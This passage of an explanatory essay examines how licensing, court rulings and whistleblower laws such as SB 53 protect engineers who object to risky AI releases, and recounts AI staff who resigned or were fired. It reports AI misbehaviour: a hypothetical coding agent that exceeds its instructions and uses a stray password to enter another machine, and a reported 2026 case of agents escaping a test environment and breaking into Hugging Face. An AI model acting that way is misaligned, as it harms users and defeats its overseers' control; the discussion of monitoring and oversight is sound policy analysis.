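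IEEE can also censure, suspend or expel members. Unlike the other two, it has a support procedure, which it created after the BART case. Under its bylaws it "may" offer help, which can include a court brief like the one it filed in that case. The engineer can't demand a brief, and a brief doesn't cover her legal fees.

The procedure's first well-known user was Virginia Edgerton, an information scientist employed by New York City. In 1977 she feared that a new system for prosecutors would slow the dispatch of police cars, because both would run on the same computer. Her supervisor rejected the concern. She wrote to the committee in charge of the project and lost her job. IEEE investigated, published a report that supported her and later gave her an award, but the city did not take her back.

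IEEE has since become more cautious. Its ethics committee opened a hotline for engineers in 1996, and the institute's leaders closed it the following year. The bylaws now forbid the committee to invite complaints or advise individuals. An engineer deciding whether she may approve a release therefore can't get an answer from the body that interprets her code, although she can ask for support if she later loses her job over the decision.

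### For and against licensing AI engineers

Strümke and colleagues favour a mandatory licence because anyone who replaced an engineer who refused would have to follow the same rules. A licence would also make it risky for an engineer to approve a bad release, because a licensing board could end her career, while her manager can only take away her job. A board's rules are also state regulations, which carry more weight in court than a private society's code. David Parnas, a computer scientist who supported the licensing of software engineers in Canada, argued in 2002 that the public needs the same assurance about the people who write critical software as about other engineers.

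ACM's council opposed licensing in 1999 as premature and unlikely to improve software. In 2002 John Knight and Nancy Leveson, two specialists in software safety, argued that the standard exams tested subjects such as thermodynamics that few programmers use, and that there was no agreed body of knowledge to test instead. They also worried that a licence would give the public false confidence. AI makes the exam problem worse because nobody can yet show by calculation that an agent is safe, as a structural engineer can for a beam. An exam that takes several years to prepare would also be out of date by the time the first candidates sat it.

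Licensing also has drawbacks that its supporters tend to overlook. A 2015 White House report on licensed occupations found that licences usually raise prices, while most studies did not find that they improve quality or safety. The studies mostly concerned jobs such as dentistry and hairdressing, so they are a weak guide to AI, but given their findings, the burden of proof is on those who want a new licence. Large developers could absorb the cost more easily than small ones. Licensing also does not guarantee safe work, since the engineers of the Kansas City walkways were licensed when they made their mistake.

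The most promising licensing scheme would cover very few people. A state could require one licensed engineer to approve certain releases, such as agents that act on other people's machines without asking, and let everyone else work unlicensed, as with Massachusetts gas projects. The engineer would need a standard to apply, such as a published limit on how often an agent may exceed its instructions. Without one, a board could hardly discipline her for approving an agent that does so in three sessions out of a hundred, and she would have trouble proving that she was right to refuse.

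### When a court treats a code as public policy

Unless a contract or statute provides otherwise, an American employer can generally dismiss an employee for any reason or none. Older cases gave little protection to employees who objected to their employer's decisions. George Geary, who sold steel pipe for U.S. Steel, thought a new product was dangerous and had not been tested enough. He told a vice-president, and by his account the company withdrew the product and then fired him. Pennsylvania's highest court upheld the dismissal in 1974, partly because judging product safety was not his job.

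Most states now forbid dismissals that violate public policy, and the question for engineers is whether a professional code counts as a source of that policy. The leading case is *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.*, decided by New Jersey's Supreme Court in 1980. Grace Pierce, a physician, directed research at Ortho on a liquid diarrhoea medicine meant partly for infants. It contained 44 times as much saccharin as regulators allowed in a can of diet soft drink, and scientists then disagreed about whether saccharin caused cancer. Her team at first agreed that the formula was unsuitable, but later gave in to management pressure to proceed. Only Pierce refused to start human trials. Her superiors took her off the project and, in her view, demoted her, so she resigned and sued.

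The court ruled against Pierce but held that employees can sue if they are fired for refusing to violate a "clear mandate of public policy", which a professional code may sometimes contain. A code that serves only the profession's interests doesn't count, and neither do personal morals. Pierce relied on the Hippocratic oath, which in the court's view did not clearly forbid research on a controversial ingredient. No clinical trial was imminent either, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still had to permit it. The court feared chaos if one doctor could halt a company's research on grounds of conscience.

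On the approval prompts, the manager would probably cite the same reasoning and argue that competent people disagree about the risk and that the code doesn't specify how many bad sessions are too many. But part of that reasoning favours the engineer. Pierce's employer could not have harmed infants simply by overruling her, because the FDA had to approve the medicine before they could receive it. The coding agent can reach customers without any agency's approval.

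A health insurer in Colorado fired Diana Mariani, an accountant, after she objected to accounting that she considered misleading. In 1996 the state's Supreme Court let her case go to trial, relying on a conduct rule that forbade accountants to misrepresent facts or subordinate their judgment to others. The court held that a professional code can express public policy if it protects the public, clearly requires or forbids an action, and deals with more than technical matters. A court should also weigh the public's interest against the employer's need to make business decisions.

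Clause 1.03 of the Software Engineering Code might pass most of these tests, since it protects the public and is clear about when engineers may not approve software. ACM's request for "extraordinary care" is much vaguer. However, the Software Engineering Code comes from two private societies, while the rule in Mariani's case came from a state board with power over her licence.

California's Supreme Court requires an employee who claims to have been fired in violation of public policy to base that policy on a constitution, a statute or a regulation, so a professional code alone is probably not enough. In 1998 the court allowed a claim by Richard Green, an inspector who said that his employer had fired him for objecting to the shipment of aircraft parts that had failed inspection. His claim could proceed because federal regulations governed the safety of the parts. An engineer fired for following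 her code therefore needs a law that imposes the same duty, and before 2026 few laws covering AI agents could have met that need.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. State law already protected employees who reported violations of law, according to the counsel's digest in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). SB 53 adds protection for employees who report some dangers that may be legal.

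The act applies to frontier developers, which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The act usually doesn't cover a company that sells a coding agent built on somebody else's model, however risky the agent is.

The whistleblower rules are in a separate chapter of the act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces. They protect a "covered employee", defined as one who is "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a model that escapes control and injures someone, and stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that lead to injury or damage. A covered employee may report two things if she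 has reasonable cause to believe them:

- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.
- The developer has violated the act, for example by failing to follow the safety framework that a large developer must publish.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

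The coding agent's behaviour fits this definition better than the damage does. When the agent used a stray password to enter a second machine, it arguably evaded its user's control. Turning the prompts off also makes it easier to show a lack of meaningful human oversight, because somebody approves each action when they are on. But the damage has to come from one incident. If 300 sessions a day went badly and each cost a customer $10,000, none of the roughly $1.1 billion annual loss would count as catastrophic. The engineer would have to argue that one intrusion, say into a large hospital's network, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, which is possible, but her test results don't show it.

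Reporting a violation of the act is easier, because the violation need not threaten 50 lives. Suppose the company is a large developer and has promised in its framework that a safety committee will review any change to an agent's safeguards. If the manager makes a change without that review, the company has broken its own framework and therefore the law, and the engineer can report it. But this protection depends on what the company chose to promise, and the company can change the framework and publish the new version with its reasons up to 30 days later.

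A covered employee may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include journalists. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, and an employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it. She gets monthly updates, and the company's officers and directors see the reports at least once a quarter, except for any who are accused in them. Anonymity won't help much if only one engineer ran the tests, and a system released a few days after the report could be in use for weeks before the first update.

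The act's rules on proof are more favourable to her. If the company fires her three weeks after her report, she has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A vague reference to restructuring would probably fail. This test, which California's general whistleblower law has used for about two decades, is one of the strongest parts of the act. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), employees can bring such cases themselves, whereas only the Attorney General can seek the penalties of up to $1 million for other violations. A judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the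 firing would frighten other employees into silence.

### Objections to SB 53

Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The definition of a covered employee leaves out contractors and may leave out an engineer whose job is to build features, even if she is the first to see a model misbehave. A similar definition might have excluded Ed Pierson, who warned Boeing about its factory, because he was in charge of production, not design safety.

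Supporters can reply that SB 53 leaves the general whistleblower law intact, so any employee, covered or not, may still report a violation of SB 53 under that law. This helps employees report broken promises in a safety framework, but it doesn't help a programmer who sees a danger that breaks no law, or a contractor who isn't legally an employee.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) criticise SB 53's threshold in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, writing that the act protects safety disclosures only when the risk is catastrophic. This is true of dangers that break no rule, but the act also protects reports that a developer has violated it. An engineer who expects an AI agent to kill ten people has no protection under SB 53 unless the company has also broken the act.

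One argument for the high threshold is that the act was meant to deal with the worst risks from a few very large models, and that companies would resist a law that made every worry about a product a protected disclosure. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, calls the act a critical first step that should produce evidence for later policies. That is a fair defence of its reporting duties, but it is less convincing for the whistleblower rules, because they don't protect people who might supply evidence of smaller dangers. From 2027 the Attorney General must publish yearly summaries of employees' reports, which will make it easier to judge how many people use the rules.

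### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A bill in the U.S. Senate, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would protect more people and cover smaller dangers. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job and however small the company. It would protect them when they report security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI, violations of federal law, or any failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

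In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin notes that whistleblowers would not have to prove that anyone broke the law. Luskin describes the test as one of good faith, but the bill requires a reasonable belief, so a sincere engineer with no evidence could fail it.

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required a catastrophe. In a 2010 case about the staffing of the U.S. Park Police, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might occur and how serious it would be. The engineer's tests help her on the first two points because the problem occurred in a few sessions in every hundred and the agent would run every day. Lost files might not be serious enough to count as a danger to public safety, but a break-in at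 a hospital should be.

As worded, the bill protects reports of a failure to respond to a danger, rather than reports of the danger itself. When the engineer first tells her manager about the bad sessions, her report may not be covered, because he has not yet failed to respond. Once he overrules her, she can report that. If he installs a sandbox, the company can say it responded appropriately. A sensible court would probably protect her first report too, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words.

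Under the bill, an employee who suffers retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court and ask for a jury if the department had not decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, double her lost pay, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No employment contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) emphasises that she would have six years to bring a claim, but that limit applies only to the lawsuit. The initial complaint would follow the procedures of an aviation law that allows 90 days, so an engineer who relied on the six years could miss the first deadline and lose her case.

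The bill had not become law at the start of December 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley's office reported in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had urged the Senate committee in charge of it to act. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, but Legal 500 still described it as pending on 5 November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the defence bill's prospects uncertain. Lawmakers were still negotiating its contents on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If neither bill passes before the new Congress meets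 in January 2027, the senators will have to start again.

Another federal bill could weaken the state laws. In June, Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* described the draft, which combined whistleblower protections with a three-year ban on state laws about model development. Saxena's (2026) *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* reported that the office of Representative Lori Trahan, who helped write it, said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal ones. By November, Trahan was rewriting the safety part so that it would override only less stringent state laws, according to Lau and colleagues. Congress has not settled the wording that would determine whether SB 53's whistleblower rules survive.

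AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants Grassley's bill to bar companies from using confidentiality or non-disparagement agreements to impede reports, and to let courts order relief before a case ends. SB 53 already gives covered employees both protections. AIWI also wants the bill to protect people who go public after other reports have failed, or when the danger is imminent and serious. European law already has a similar rule.

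### The European Union's whistleblower rules

The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of that act, and the extension took effect on 2 August 2026. The directive covers employees, contractors, trainees, shareholders and job applicants, if they had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true.

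Under the EU's whistleblower directive, employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. An employee can skip this channel and go directly to a public authority. The European Commission opened an online channel for reports about the AI Act in November 2025. An employee can go to the press if an earlier report to an authority brought no appropriate action in time, or if she has reason to believe that the danger to the public is imminent or manifest. De George's conditions are stricter than the directive because they would require her to exhaust the company's own channels first. If her employer punishes her for reporting, it has to prove that it had another good reason.

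The directive's main limit is that it protects reports of breaches, so the engineer has to find a rule that the release breaks. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, but a general coding agent is not normally one of them. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and removing a safeguard without any assessment could breach that duty. The directive also covers acts that defeat the purpose of a rule without plainly breaking it, which would help her. She needs to work in Europe, though. An engineer in San Francisco can use the Commission's online channel, but a European court is unlikely to reinstate her.

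### New York's RAISE Act and its general whistleblower law

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 and imposes duties much like those of SB 53, including publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents. It has no whistleblower chapter, but New York rewrote its general whistleblower law in 2022, and in some ways that law is better for an AI engineer than anything in SB 53.

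Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects an employee who reports a practice that she reasonably believes is illegal or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It applies to every industry and covers individual contractors and former employees. The danger does not have to meet a threshold of 50 victims. The RAISE Act adds legal duties whose violation she can report. She must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to an authority, unless she has reason to expect serious harm or the destruction of evidence.

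If the engineer works in the company's New York office, she can therefore report the prompts without having to show that the company broke a promise in its safety framework. The manager would argue that a few deleted folders threaten property, not public health or safety. The intrusion is again her best evidence, and she should explain how it could harm a hospital.

### Protection for refusing to do the work

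The Software Engineering Code may require the engineer to refuse to approve the release as well as report the danger, and she may also want to refuse to write the change. Most laws written for AI do not cover these refusals.

| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | Protection for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks and violations of the act | None of its own |
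| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | Violations of law | Yes, if the work would break a law or regulation |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not in force) | Employees and contractors, current or former | Security lapses, violations of federal law, failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | None |
| EU directive and AI Act | Workers, contractors, applicants and others | Breaches of the AI Act | None specific to refusal |
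| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees and individual contractors, current or former | Violations of law, substantial and specific dangers | Yes, in both cases |

New York's law protects an employee who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" a practice that the employee could have reported. This comes closest to giving legal force to the refusals that engineers' codes call for. The protection depends on the danger rather than the code, so engineers have it even if they don't know of ACM. Courts have had few chances to apply the 2022 wording to software, and none of the well-known cases concerns an AI agent.

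California law protects an engineer who refuses to take part in an activity that would violate a statute or regulation. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so refusing to help break a framework should also be protected. This reading is sensible, but no court seems to have tested it. Refusing is also riskier than reporting, because a state appeals court held in 2019 that the refused activity must be one that would actually break the law, whereas a reasonable belief is enough for a report. An engineer who refuses because she has misread the framework may lose her protection.

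Congress has protected workers who refuse tasks in other industries. Nuclear workers may refuse to take part in a practice that federal nuclear law forbids, once they have told their employer what is illegal about it. A 2008 consumer-product law protects employees who refuse a task they reasonably believe violates product-safety rules. Congress could adapt either clause for Grassley's bill. The general workplace-safety rule is less useful because it covers workers who refuse to expose themselves to death or serious injury, whereas the coding agent puts customers at risk.

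Refusing as a group gives engineers some added protection, but it is limited. Federal labour law protects employees who act together over pay or working conditions, even without a union. The labour board has not protected complaints purely about the safety of customers or patients in the same way. Engineers who refuse together to write a change because the schedule is exhausting them may therefore be better protected than those who refuse because the change could harm hospital patients.

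All these laws also allow the company to give the work to somebody else. If the New York engineer loses her job for refusing, a court can order the company to reinstate her, compensate her for what she lost and sometimes pay punitive damages, but by then the prompts could have been off for two years.

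## AI company staff who objected, and what happened to them

Laws against retaliation do little to protect employees who have promised never to criticise their employer. Many people who left OpenAI before May 2024 had signed non-disparagement agreements that also forbade them to mention the agreements existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign the company's exit agreement when he left in April 2024. This put at risk his vested shares, which Sayidali and colleagues valued at nearly $2 million. He had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Vox reported on the agreements in May, and within about a week OpenAI released most former employees from them and promised not to take anyone's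 vested shares. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to cancel vested shares. OpenAI said it had never cancelled any.

Kokotajlo's refusal is one of the clearest successes by a dissenter at an AI company. Although it changed a contract rather than a product, it greatly reduced the financial risk of criticizing the company for everyone who left after him.

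### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). In passages that VentureBeat reproduces, they argued that employees are among the few people who can hold these companies to account while governments do not. They also said that confidentiality agreements kept employees quiet, and that whistleblower laws mostly protected reports of illegal conduct, whereas many of the risks were still legal.

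They asked AI companies to make four commitments, most of which The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* summarises:

- not to use agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding money people have earned
- to give staff a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body
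- to support a culture of open criticism, as long as trade secrets stay protected
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last request is close to De George's rule that engineers may go public once they have exhausted internal channels. None of the four requests was for a company to delay or change a particular system.

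Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for calling OpenAI reckless without offering many details. That was fair, but confidentiality agreements cover such details, so the people with the best evidence had the most to lose by giving it. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The company replied that staff could already raise concerns at regular question-and-answer sessions with the board and at its leaders' office hours, though employees who are afraid of their managers are unlikely to use either.

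### What the companies now promise

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, three months after whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that its agreements discouraged reports to regulators. The policy offers an anonymous hotline, bans retaliation, and confirms that employees may report to government agencies. Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. That October, it promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy (its rules for handling dangerous models) that future agreements would not stop anyone from raising such concerns in public. The policy also gave staff an anonymous way to report violations of its rules. Google's public code of conduct bans retaliation against employees who report violations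 of the law or of company rules, but it isn't written with AI risk in mind. Since January 2026, SB 53 has also required large developers in California to have an anonymous internal reporting channel.

On paper, these policies grant much of what the letter's first two points asked for. No large developer seems to have accepted the fourth point, on publishing confidential information as a last resort. The bans on retaliation also have a built-in weakness, because they depend on why the company punished somebody, which usually only the company knows.

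### Resigning in public

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. He said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team was struggling to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. Altman agreed and said the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI closed the team the same week and said it was spreading the work across its research groups. By August, nearly half of the staff who had focused on AGI safety had left, according to a former researcher quoted in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). Some may have left for reasons other than dissent, but the departures still left fewer people inside the company to object to the next release.

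Scripps News reported that two researchers publicly explained their resignations in the same week of February 2026. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Users had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and careers, and she feared that an advertising business built on those conversations would give the company a reason to manipulate people in ways nobody yet understands. OpenAI had said earlier that it was looking for sustainable sources of revenue, and did not respond to Scripps. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, wrote that "the world is in peril" and that it was hard to make sure an organisation's principles really guided its actions. Scripps carried no response from Anthropic. Hitzig objected to a specific decision that OpenAI could reverse, but the passages Scripps quoted from Sharma don't identify one, so it is hard to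 see what Anthropic could have changed in response.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 drew a much larger response. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". In a New York Times article republished by The Irish Times, he said that incidents such as a July break-in by OpenAI's agents had worried him more and more until "eventually it kind of snapped". Colleagues at Anthropic wrote to each other that he had only said publicly what they had all been saying in group chats. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Julie Steele at OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch at Google DeepMind also spoke up under their own names.

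Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman quickly agreed. Coxon may have affected the timing but probably didn't change Amodei's mind, since more than a thousand AI company employees had already signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July.

### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon resigned. The group wants stronger safeguards and aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Addressing people who were considering resigning too, she asked those who stayed to think about "how to use your leverage in staying". As in the game with twenty engineers, that leverage depends on what the others will do, and a coalition could let them learn each other's intentions before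 anyone takes the risk.

Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that many people at these companies want to do the right thing, and that the companies fear staff will decide they work for "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. That fear might give staff this leverage, which is plausible for researchers whom several companies are trying to recruit, but less so for an engineer whose job hundreds of applicants could do. The coalition's stated aims are also general, so members who agree on "stronger safeguards" may still disagree about whether to delay a particular release.

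### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped from the environment in which the company was testing their hacking skills, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives. The letter relies on reporting by The New York Times, not on the findings of an inquiry. The lawmakers add that OpenAI didn't mention the warnings when it replied in August to an earlier letter about the break-in.

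At the end of October, OpenAI said that its new monitors had raised the alarm more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the break-in. Like Uber's claim about its improved braking software, this result came from a test on an incident the company had already studied. It still suggests that what the two employees were asking for was feasible, and 30 hours would have been plenty of time for someone to switch the agents off.

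### Three safety researchers lose their jobs

Around 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had been objecting to changes that could make its models harder to oversee. Many current models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, and people can read this "chain of thought" to see what an agent is planning. In 2025 Balesni and Korbak had led a paper, co-written by Wang and others, that urged companies to preserve this ability. By the summer of 2026 people at several companies were discussing designs for models that would reason for longer and write down less.

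The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal investigation, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid the more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

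Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates dangerous AI capabilities. METR was investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak says he warned colleagues that it would not get enough access. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". OpenAI opened a leak investigation, and its security staff asked several employees, including the three researchers, to come to meetings. The security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to auto-delete. A week later OpenAI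 fired the three in separate meetings, all at 2 p.m.

The researchers gave their side on 8 October, in posts and an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. OpenAI answered the next day, and Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces its statement. The main disagreements, including what both sides later told reporters, are these:

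| Issue | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | OpenAI told Balesni and Korbak that it was their contact with outside safety groups, and told Wang that it was her access to an executive's email | They broke "clear policies" on sensitive information, more than once |
| Leaks | They never shared confidential information outside the company | They mishandled sensitive information, and not only in their work with outside evaluators |
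| Signal | Disappearing messages are a normal security precaution | Signal was not approved, but it was not the only reason |
| The executive's email | Wang had asked the company to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not a problem |
| Safety concerns | Korbak and Balesni believe these were the real reason | It has never fired anyone for raising concerns |

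Both sides agree that OpenAI fired all three, that Signal played a part, and that Korbak's job included talking to METR. OpenAI has not said publicly what information it accuses them of mishandling. The three say they never received a written explanation, and Korbak wrote that nobody told him what he had said or when, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes the open letter, in which the researchers also deny being the source of The Information's article and say they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

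### Weighing the two accounts

Some of the record favours OpenAI. It had chosen Korbak to work with METR and let Balesni argue against the opaque designs for months, which would be unusual for a company that punishes such arguments. It had a genuine leak to investigate, and employers often keep the details of a dismissal private. But it gave the three employees different reasons, by their account put none of them in writing, and later said it had no problem with the access that Wang says it fired her for. The absence of the missing messages weakens both sides' cases, since the messages might have shown either a leak or proper conversations.

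All three were outspoken, but that is weaker evidence than it seems that they were fired for it. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers, 20 of them outspoken. The outspoken ones deal with more outsiders, so 10 of them break a rule on confidential information, compared with 8 of the other 80. If the company fires everyone who breaks the rule, and fires them only for that, 10 of the 18 people fired (56%) will be outspoken, although outspoken researchers make up only 20% of the team.

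A better test is whether OpenAI treated quieter employees the same way. Its investigators questioned other people too, and if Korbak is right that disappearing messages are common in Silicon Valley, some of his colleagues must use them. If those colleagues also wrote to outside researchers on Signal and kept their jobs, the researchers' account would be much more believable. OpenAI could publish an anonymous summary of how it dealt with similar cases, and a lawsuit might force it to, because SB 53 could require it to prove that it had independent reasons for the dismissals.

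In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also said that OpenAI had reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about its poor security. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* relays this account but warns that it is one-sided. OpenAI later said that the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal. In January 2026, it likewise denied firing a safety executive for opposing its planned "adult mode".

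The three researchers dismissed in October say they had permission to talk to outsiders, and OpenAI says they broke its confidentiality rules. Lawmakers have called the three "whistleblowers", a word that doesn't fit either account well. Without more details, the evidence so far doesn't establish that the dismissals were retaliation or that OpenAI's explanation is correct.

### Talking to outside evaluators after the dismissals

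The dismissals may have silenced other employees, whatever OpenAI's motive was. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but it would be surprising if nobody felt that way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study of its own staff gave perceived reprisals as much weight as real ones because both can keep people from speaking up. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI told staff in a memo that it "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included keeping models' reasoning readable and continuing to work with outside evaluators. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

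The 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and to say what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason to fire them. They gave him until 13 November to answer.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. It may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. An engineer who reports a problem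 to Apollo therefore reaches someone who can investigate it, but the public may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm a finding. Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", in a comment quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives employees clearer guidance. Anthropic announced in October that METR's staff would get "employee-like access", and told its own employees to share information with them except in listed categories such as model architectures. Employees can check the list before they speak. Korbak has asked all the companies for rules like this. Such rules would protect a careful employee better than a general promise not to retaliate, because it is easier to prove that a topic was not on a list than to prove why a manager fired someone. But Balesni's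 concern was about architecture, so under the same rule he would have needed special permission to discuss a model's design with METR.

### Whether anyone cited a professional code

The Right to Warn letter does not mention ACM, IEEE or any other professional society, and neither do the published statements quoted here from Kokotajlo, Leike, Hitzig, Sharma, Coxon and the three fired researchers. Some of them may have cited a professional code elsewhere, such as in a private memo or an interview. The fired researchers wrote that they had acted "in line with OpenAI's mission" and within its working norms. Leike pointed to a broken promise of computing power, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff refers to a company's own safety commitments, and Coxon spoke of the danger to everybody's lives.

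This makes sense because a company can easily dismiss the rules of a society it never joined, but breaking its own promises is embarrassing. Widder and colleagues found that a specific company policy helped one engineer more than codes helped others. Many of these people are also researchers who may not think of themselves as engineers. Luegenbiehl and Davis would reply that people can follow a professional norm without knowing where it is written down. Balesni or Coxon may have done so, but nobody could distinguish that from following ordinary conscience.

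A code would not have settled the October dispute either. ACM's confidentiality rule would support Balesni if he removed the secrets and had permission to share the rest, but count against him if he leaked a design to someone who was not an appropriate authority. The two sides disagree about which he did.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

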